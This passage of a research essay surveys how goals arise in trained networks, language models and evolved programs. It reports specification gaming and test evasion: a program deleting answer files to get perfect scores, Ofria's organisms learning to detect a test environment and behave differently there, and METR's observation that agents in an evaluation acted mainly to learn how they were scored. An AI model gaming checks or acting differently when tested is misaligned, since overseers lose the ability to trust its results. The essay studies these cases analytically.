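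Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a closely related network with 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid. They tested the network on 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so it was far from ignoring the cheese. The wider training region plausibly explains this, since networks trained with the cheese only in the top right 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 squares did not pursue it outside the top right 5 × 5 area.

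Distance partly predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. Always predicting the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: from the cheese to the corner, and from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. The closer the cheese was, the more likely the mouse was to go to it. An effect of straight-line distance would be surprising, since the mouse has to walk around walls, but the evidence for it is weak because dropping that distance from the model lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

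Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on context. The network's choices alone would also fit a single goal with two terms, one for nearby cheese and one for the corner. Learning more requires looking at the activations, the numbers that the network calculates to get from the image to an action.

About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of activations, each 16 × 16 and roughly corresponding to the maze. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found eleven that tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in these grids with ones recorded in other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. This suggests that the grids carry mostly, but not only, information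 about the cheese.

The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the control was far from complete, and it was weaker for places far from the route to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues measured it by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a chosen square. Averaged over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647. Changing all eleven grids raised it to 0.695. At those rates, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively, though it might still arrive by a less direct route. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

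I think most of these edits changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, rather than the mouse's goal. They resemble moving a block in a planner's description of the table. In another experiment that supports this interpretation, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

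The best evidence for a separate tendency towards the corner comes from a similar edit, based on a maze with a more accessible top right corner. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, though subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. The researchers could combine this edit with the cheese subtraction and get both effects. So the network seems to have at least partly separate mechanisms for seeking the cheese and the corner, as we would expect from the account given by Turner, who supervised the study. The researchers did not have to find a search process inside the network to get this evidence.

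### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Levels differ a great deal and a solution to one rarely solves another, so Hubinger and colleagues would expect search to help with this kind of task.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network trained on 250 million moves. It has memory and runs three rounds of internal calculation before each move, but nobody gave it a planning algorithm or a model of the game's rules. Earlier work had found that such networks solve more levels if they get extra time. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), showing the network the first position ten times improves its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

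Better performance with more time suggests that a network is planning, but a collection of learned responses might also benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions.

To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers called linear probes. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, one probe used the 32 activations at that location to predict whether the player would push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted how the player would next step onto the square. Each probe had five possible outputs (up, down, left, right and never), so it needed only 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute a Sokoban solution on its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested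 them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than ones given only the board.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. Bush and colleagues watched the arrows change while the network calculated. Several paths grew at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, which they compare to a parallel search from both ends. In one example, the network began with an appealing route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mostly from examples like this, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

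A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues altered the activations that represent the plan, and could make the agent form and carry out plans that they chose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also finds that the plans affect behaviour. Extra time helps because it stops the agent from making a greedy move before a longer plan has settled, and the agent sometimes gains that time by pacing back and forth. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* locates part of the mechanism in the network's grids of activations, many of which directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later in the game.

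This is good evidence that training can produce something like a search without anyone programming it. It is less clear that training produced a stored goal. The arrows represent where the boxes will go, not which final positions count as success. A planner has a separate formula for success, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser also requires an explicit objective. In the Sokoban network, the aim of getting boxes onto targets may exist only in how paths grow from boxes and targets towards each other. Showing that there is a separate goal would require finding activations that make the network plan for a different result, such as keeping every box off the targets, and solve the new problem just as well. The 2024 Sokoban paper presents its network as a test case for identifying a model's goal, in the hope that such work will eventually help to correct goal misgeneralisation.

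### What an edit can achieve

Editing these networks has a much narrower range of effects than rewriting a planner's goal line. Mini and colleagues could send the mouse to a new place, but they did not make it look for a new kind of object. They had to apply the edit each time the network chose a move, and they found a suitable strength by trial and error on one maze. Bush and colleagues could change the network's plan for a Sokoban level, but this did not settle what the network would aim for on the next level.

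Retraining can make larger changes, but a programmer who wants the CoinRun agent to pursue coins has nothing to correct in the reward function. Moving the coins in some of the training levels successfully corrected the agent's behavior.

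## Studies of goals in large language models

A programmer has to retrain the CoinRun agent to redirect it, but anyone can redirect a large language model by typing a different request. Both are neural networks, but the language model receives its task as a sentence that a person can read and change, much as a planner does.

### Three objectives in one system

Developers usually train a language model in two stages with different objectives. In the first stage, the network learns to predict each next token of existing text. The loss is the same as in the earlier example of copying a skilled mouse, with the next token in place of the recorded move. In the second stage, developers reward whole answers. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or from a program that checks them, for example by running tests on code. A user then adds a third objective by writing a goal in the prompt,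 the text the model receives as input.

When a user asks a language model for the highest possible tower of two blocks, only the goal in the prompt requires a high tower. The next-token loss measures how well the network predicts text, including text by people who build bad towers. The reward depends on what the raters or the checking program favoured, which might include short answers.

This third objective makes the contrast between explicit symbolic goals and implicit neural ones less clear. If the user asks for the lowest tower instead, a capable model will choose different blocks, although its weights are the same. Editing the sentence in the prompt therefore changes what the model does, much as editing the goal line changes what the planner INTERPLAN does.

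A symbolic planner checks its plans against its stated goal with code that a programmer can read. In a language model, the weights determine what effect a goal stated in the prompt has, and the loss and the reward shaped those weights. The prompt also has no separate place for a goal. Instructions, facts and irrelevant remarks reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect what it does. So the goal is explicit, but researchers have to measure how far the model pursues it.

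### How fully a model uses its abilities

A model that builds a poor tower may lack the skill to build a better one, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these explanations by measuring each model's abilities on smaller tasks. Their score for goal-directedness is

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

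R is the reward the model earns, such as the height of its tower. R₀ is what it would earn by acting at random, R* is the most it could earn with its measured abilities, and E means the average. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor and it does the task badly. A score of 0 means it does no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

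For example, take four blocks that are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best tower is 19 cm. If a model measures the blocks well enough to average 18.8 cm but averages only 18.1 cm, its score is (18.1 − 16)/(18.8 − 16) = 2.1/2.8 = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues used a text version of Blocksworld, a kind of block-stacking problem that symbolic planners solve. The model writes one action at a time, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and a program returns the result. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, but the model can measure a block any number of times. With one measurement of each, a 9 cm block will seem taller than a 10 cm block about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging four measurements of each reduces this to about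 7 per cent.

| Task | Goal in the prompt | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting divisions |
| Plan and Execute | Choose such a division and build it | The same, plus building a given pair of towers |
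| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had the same chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

To estimate R* for Information Gathering, the researchers asked each model for the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The other tasks used similar simulations.

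The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. It left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because they often made up the program's replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Most other models fell clearly short on some tasks, especially Information Gathering, though several got full scores on Cognitive Effort.

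Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor arrangement without doing so. In another run, on Information Gathering, it measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers that the researchers specified, but their scores fell to no better than the other models' when they also had to choose the design.

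Long conversations can make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but it still did worse than its measured abilities allowed.

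If a model also makes too little effort on the subtasks, the researchers would underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that later training may have taught models to give short outputs and finish promptly, and taking few measurements would serve that objective. A low score could therefore mean that the model pursues no goal very strongly, or that it pursues both the prompt's goal and one learned in training.

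### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They then showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked about each pair ten times in each order.

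The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices, giving every outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

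Coherence rose with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle like the one among Omohundro's three cities, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

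Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and they distinguish these values from the reward used in training.

They also tried to change a model's ranking of outcomes by training Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on about 10,000 choices by a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But when asked open questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before training. Training can therefore change which outcomes a model chooses from a pair without making its open answers follow the new ranking more closely.

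Models sometimes choose "A" whichever option has that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging the answers over both orders of the options makes their utility functions fit better. But averaging turns any fixed habit of answering "A" into an even split between the options. The fit could also improve if the model had a weak preference that the habit masked, so the improvement doesn't establish that the model is indifferent.

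Another difficulty is that the choices are hypothetical, since the models never receive what they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.4, to choose between two tasks and then perform the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, although several models had large position biases, which the researchers corrected for statistically. Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence.

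Wang and colleagues found that models choosing between a short and a long version of the same task picked the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They consider this hard to explain by training, which often rewards models for doing tedious tasks. The models also preferred questions whose ideal answers resemble what they write when free to write anything, which the researchers call a preference for leisure. A less interesting explanation is that a network trained to predict text tends to choose whatever leads to the text it was already most likely to produce.

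### Preferences that do not motivate

If a model's fitted utilities describe goals, the model might work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities with the method from *Utility Engineering*. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fitting.

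They then entered the models in a writing competition, with essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese as the tasks. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries without knowing what the prompt had promised. Other comparisons tested whether anything could change the quality of the work.

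| Version tested | Compared with | How often the tested version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of entries, is indistinguishable from chance. The second rules out the explanations that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. The fourth shows that a promised outcome can make a difference, which makes it less likely that the models ignored the promises. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from later training rather than from the fitted utilities.

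Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences have incentive value or affect behaviour in other contexts. This conclusion is a little broader than their experiment, which tested only the quality of writing. They cite work by Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on performance. A model's ranking of outcomes may therefore affect its decisions about those outcomes without making it write a better essay to bring about one it prefers.

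### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency by giving models the same task many times. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose answers differ but average out to the correct one.

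In the coding tasks, if a model's code passes a certain test with probability p, and the error is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the average error is 1 − p. This is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the model's success rate. A model that improves from passing one time in ten to nine times in ten therefore has its incoherence rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With several tests, the measure also depends on how the failures are spread across them. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, while a model that always passes one and always fails the other has the same average score but an incoherence of 0.

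Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts with longer and shorter reasoning on the same question. The attempts with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent, despite similar accuracy.

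Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also had o4-mini attempt each science question 320 times and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group. Attempts can't be averaged in this way when an action is irreversible, such as a robot dropping a vase.

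An experiment by Hägele and colleagues clearly separates two of a language model's objectives. They trained networks to predict the steps of a program descending a bowl-shaped function, with the steps written as strings of digits. The training objective was the next-token loss, while the program's objective was to reach the bottom of the bowl. Larger networks predicted the steps better. When the networks had to continue from their own predictions, their bias shrank faster with size than their variance did. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

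Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that Hägele and colleagues switch between their technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. He adds that the experiments would not justify conclusions about future alignment even if the results had been the opposite. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models tested. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* agrees that the main observation is important but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

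RobertM's first objection seems right as far as goals are concerned. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may have learned a false fact. Conversely, an agent could pursue one unwanted outcome by a different route each time, and its scores on the assigned task would vary from run to run. Bias and variance describe errors relative to the task's target, and neither corresponds directly to having a goal.

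Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from the training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which they acknowledge as a limit on their prediction, because they expect it to dominate in more capable models if developers specify the objective badly.

Their results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two studies treat randomness differently. Suppose a model chooses a kayak over a horse in six answers out of ten. A utility function that ranks the kayak higher counts as correctly predicting this preference, while a measure of variance would include the other four answers. The tasks also differ. Choosing a letter takes one token, whereas repairing software takes a long series of actions in which errors can accumulate. A model can therefore have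 a stable ranking of outcomes and still be unreliable at bringing any of them about.

### Goals that recommend the same actions

Behavioural tests can show that a model pursues the goal in its prompt, because a tester can change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes to match. They can also provide evidence against a proposed goal if the model had the ability and opportunity to pursue it but did not. They cannot distinguish between two goals that would lead to the same actions in every case tested.

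A model that aims to complete its task and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the scoring program measures the task correctly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that agents in a security evaluation seemed to act mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. To tell the two aims apart, a tester could use a scoring program with a known fault and see whether the model exploits it. But if the prompt asks for a high score, the model may exploit the fault because it was told to, so the tester would also need to vary the instructions, for example by forbidding the use of faults in the scoring.

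*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to an agent's environment with probes of its activations for information about the goal, before and after the agent reasons. As with the Sokoban network, a researcher would still have to change those activations to find out whether the agent uses the information.

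## Experiments on evolved populations

In most evolutionary computing, an individual's score affects how many altered copies it leaves but does not change the individual itself, whereas reward changes the weights of a network in training. An objective can therefore shape a population for thousands of generations without acting inside any of its members. If there is a goal, it might belong to the designer, the population or the individual. These possibilities are easier to tell apart in experiments where the designer specifies less of the objective.

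### Breeding for a score

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) cite him in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. The paper describes two common ways to produce differences in fitness on a computer. A researcher can breed from the high scorers on a fitness function, or set no target and let programs compete for memory and processing time.

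With a fitness function, one generation of the mouse population might run as follows. The program tests fifty genomes, each a list of eight moves, in ten trials per genome. It then picks fifty parents, each time drawing two genomes at random and keeping the one with more successes. Ignoring ties, the best genome becomes a parent 1.98 times on average, a middling one 0.98 times and the worst 0.02 times. The program copies each parent, giving every move a one-in-eight chance of changing, so about a third of the copies are exact ((7/8)⁸ ≈ 0.34). It may also join the first few moves of one parent to the last few of another. The fifty new genomes replace the old ones, and the cycle starts again.

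In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks to move their joints. On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but early populations evolved to be tall and rigid, and the creatures scored well by falling over. Some also somersaulted, which took them further. A rigid pole 10 metres high that topples about its base moves its centre 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. Doubling the pole's height doubles the score. Sims solved the problem by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed.

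Sims wanted locomotion and specified velocity as the objective. The population evolved towards higher velocity, but a creature that gains velocity only by toppling is not pursuing a goal, since it stays on its side if it starts there.

Another story concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by breeding altered versions of it. A version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. A test that the output had the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

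In a related experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. One program deleted the answer files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. EURISKO's heuristic had also interfered with its own scoring, but it raised only its own worth. The program that deleted the files gained no advantage over its peers, so selection would not have favoured it. A chance mutation is enough to explain the deletion, and it would be odd to describe the program as pursuing fitness.

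Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often digital evolution goes wrong in these ways. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

### Breeding for difference

A better fitness function might have helped Sims evolve walking creatures sooner. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) doubt that improving the fitness function works for ambitious aims, because the intermediate steps towards a solution often do not resemble it. Their alternative, novelty search, breeds from the individuals whose behaviour differs most from what the search has already found.

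They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal in a maze. A neural network controls the robot, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. For comparison, they also evolved robots with an ordinary fitness function, a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The maze contains dead ends that finish close to the goal, so a population selected by this score can get stuck in one.

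The novelty score of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots most similar to x, taken from the current population and from an archive of robots that were unusual when they appeared. In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions.

Suppose the goal is at (5, 6), a dead end stops at (5, 5), and the only three earlier robots all finished there. With k = 3, another robot that finishes in the dead end has a novelty of 0, while a robot that finishes at (0, 0) has a novelty of 50. The fitness function ranks the first robot higher, because it is 1 unit from the goal and the second is 7.8 units away. Once three robots have finished at (0, 0), a fourth that finishes there also has a novelty of 0, so a robot must finish somewhere else to score higher.

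Lehman and Stanley used the same breeding method with each score, and with random scores as a control. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average to find a solution, compared with about 56,000 for the fitness function. In the hard maze, the fitness function was no more useful than random scores. When the researchers removed two outer walls, novelty search lost nearly all its advantage, because robots could then score well by wandering off in more and more directions. It succeeded five times and the fitness function twice, a difference that is not statistically significant.

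Novelty search also worked for a simulated two-legged robot, producing controllers that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for controllers bred for distance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that novelty search solved significantly more of 360 randomly generated mazes than a search guided by a fitness function. But both methods did worse as the shortest route to the goal grew longer, and neither reliably solved many mazes where that route was more than 80 steps.

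Novelty search still uses the designer's goal. The program checks whether any robot has reached the goal and stops when one has. This is a goal test like a planner's, and it does not affect which robots breed. The designer also decides what counts as a difference in behaviour, and a robot's final position is a sensible choice for someone who wants the robot to reach a particular place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the goal.

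### Whether novelty is an objective

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty is not an objective in the sense used in evolutionary computing, even though the program scores each robot's novelty and breeds from the highest scorers. Researchers in that field use the word to describe where the search should go. Novelty favours no particular place, and what counts as novel changes as the search finds more.

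The dead-end example supports their reply. The robot at (0, 0) scores 50 at first and 0 later, although its genome and behaviour haven't changed. No fixed function J(x) of the robot can give both scores, so novelty search doesn't fit the form "find the x that maximises J(x)" if x is a robot.

The objective-function paradigm may fit novelty search if the function scores the whole archive. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, argue that novelty search has the "meta-objectives" of reaching widely across a space and leaving no large holes in it. These aims conflict. In their simulations, choosing parents mainly from recent additions made the archive spread faster but tended to leave gaps. A designer could combine the aims in a fixed score, such as the share of a maze's squares in which at least one robot has finished. That score would describe the archive, and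 a single robot could not raise it by much however well it moved.

So the designer may want a varied collection, or may want the maze solved and use variety as a means. Neither aim determines what a successful robot steers towards. The robot might use its direction sensors to head for the goal, or it might have a set of responses that suits only this maze. Moving the goal would help distinguish these two possibilities, as it did with the cheese.

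Picbreeder is a website where many users, rather than a single designer, breed pictures. A user picks the images they like from a set of variations and can publish the result for others to continue from. Each selection reflects a user's taste, but the site has no overall target, and users have bred pictures that resemble faces, cars and butterflies without having to aim for them. According to Lehman and Stanley, the immediate ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else, and users who set out to breed a particular kind of picture often failed.

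### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray removed the selectors as well. He thought that organisms bred for a predefined fitness function could not evolve ways of living that their designer had not anticipated. In the early 1990s he built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds self-copying programs.

Ray wrote a single ancestor, which is 80 instructions long and, according to the art festival Ars Electronica, contains only the code for self-replication. It locates its own beginning and end, calculates its length, obtains a block of free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then becomes a separate program. Ray (1995) explains that the parent keeps making copies in an endless loop, without measuring itself again. Forty-eight of the ancestor's instructions do nothing when they run, but they form twelve patterns of four that the program uses to locate parts of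 its own code.

Copying errors supply the variation. The University of Delaware's Messenger also describes a "time slicer" that shares out processing time evenly and a "reaper" that removes the oldest programs or those that have made the most errors. None of this code scores programs by how close they come to a target. Even so, parasites appeared. These were shorter programs that had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. Some hosts then evolved immunity, and the cycle repeated. But Lehman and Stanley note that Tierra and similar systems have all struggled to keep producing new forms.

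Calling survival or reproduction Tierra's objective explains its results only if we measure fitness by something other than the number of copies a program leaves. Ray himself wrote of "implicit fitness functions". But if a program's fitness is simply the number of copies it leaves, the fittest programs spread by definition. Had long programs replaced short ones, we would have called the long ones fitter.

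The objective-function description is more useful if we can estimate fitness in advance. When every program gets the same processing time, one with 40 instructions needs about half as long to copy itself as one with 80, so we can predict that short programs will spread. If the time slicer gives longer programs proportionally more time, they should lose this disadvantage. A researcher can test both predictions by changing the slicer. But parasites do well only while there are enough hosts, so when they are present there may be no fixed quantity that selection keeps raising, as in the replicator dynamics of rock-paper-scissors.

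Lehman and Stanley make a similar point about natural evolution. If its goal were reproduction, complex animals would be a step backwards, since they reproduce more slowly than single cells. This is a good argument against the idea that a single score has risen throughout the history of life, but it is less convincing against the claim that selection favours reproductive success locally. An elephant competes mostly with other elephants, and it can leave more descendants than they do while reproducing far more slowly than bacteria.

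The local claim can explain a surprising result from an experiment by Charles Ofria. He bred digital organisms that could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, but he wanted to stop replication from speeding up so he could study another effect separately. His system tested each new mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

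The test environment always used the same inputs, and Lehman and colleagues report that the organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop replicating. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then use the task to replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

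This apparent deception does not require any organism to have wanted to pass the test. A mutation that stopped replication in the presence of those inputs could pass, and it spread if its carriers replicated faster elsewhere. Selection for replication explains why the test failed, and suggests that a better test would have to measure organisms in their ordinary environment. This explanation does not require replication to be any individual organism's goal.

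The ancestor program in Tierra copies whatever lies between its first and last markers. If somebody inserts a useless instruction between two of its procedures, the program will measure its new length and copy that instruction too, which makes it and its descendants slower. It has no procedure for avoiding the reaper, and it would copy itself in the same way even if doing so made its line die out.

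### Creatures that judge their own situation

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave their simulated creatures something more like goals. The creatures lived in a world with food and predators, and survived and reproduced without a score from the designers. Each inherited two neural networks. An action network chose what to do, and an evaluation network used what the creature sensed to rate its situation with a single number.

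A creature's evaluation network stayed the same for life, while its action network learned. Learning made an action more likely in similar situations if the evaluation rose afterwards, and less likely if it fell. The creature therefore produced its own reward, according to a standard it had inherited.

Suppose one creature's evaluation network gives high numbers to nearby plants and another's gives them to open ground. Both can learn equally well by their own standards. The first learns to approach food, while the second learns to stand in the open, where it starves or a predator eats it. Selection then removes the second creature's evaluation network from the population. Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

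The evaluation network is much more plausibly an individual's goal than anything in Tierra's ancestor. If we swapped the two creatures' evaluation networks early in life, the first would learn to seek open ground and the second to seek plants. This resembles editing a planner's goal, though the change takes effect through learning and depends on what the creature encounters.

The connection with survival is looser. Neither network has to represent survival, and a creature that likes plants will approach a poisonous one that looks edible. Selection may not keep the evaluation network accurate either. A creature whose inherited action network already makes it approach plants can feed well even if its evaluation network undervalues them, at least until learning weakens the habit.

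### Searching for a reward function

In artificial intelligence, an engineer usually supplies the reward function. Hamidi and Deacon point out that accounts of animal learning ultimately attribute it to evolution, a view they associate with work by Satinder Singh and colleagues. In 2009, Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto had treated this as a search problem, in which one looks for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness. In symbols,

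r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the life of an agent that learns from the reward r, and F is the fitness of that life. The x in argmax J(x) is now itself an objective function.

One might expect the best reward to be fitness itself, but a simple example shows why it need not be. Suppose a mouse lives beside a box of cheese, and its fitness is the number of pieces it eats. When the box is closed, it can open the lid or wait. When the box is open, it can eat the cheese or close the lid. After it eats, a new piece appears and the lid closes. The mouse learns only from the reward that immediately follows each action, and chooses at random between actions with equal rewards. Once it has learned, it eats the following amounts on average:

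| Reward function | Pieces eaten per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating | 33 |
| 1 for eating and 0.5 for opening the lid | 50 |
| 0.5 for opening the lid | 25 |

The first reward function matches fitness exactly. But opening the lid earns no immediate reward, so the mouse has no reason to prefer it to waiting. It takes two steps on average to open the box and one more to eat. With the second reward function, the mouse opens the box immediately, so each piece takes only two steps. With the third, it also opens the box immediately, but half the time it then closes the lid without eating.

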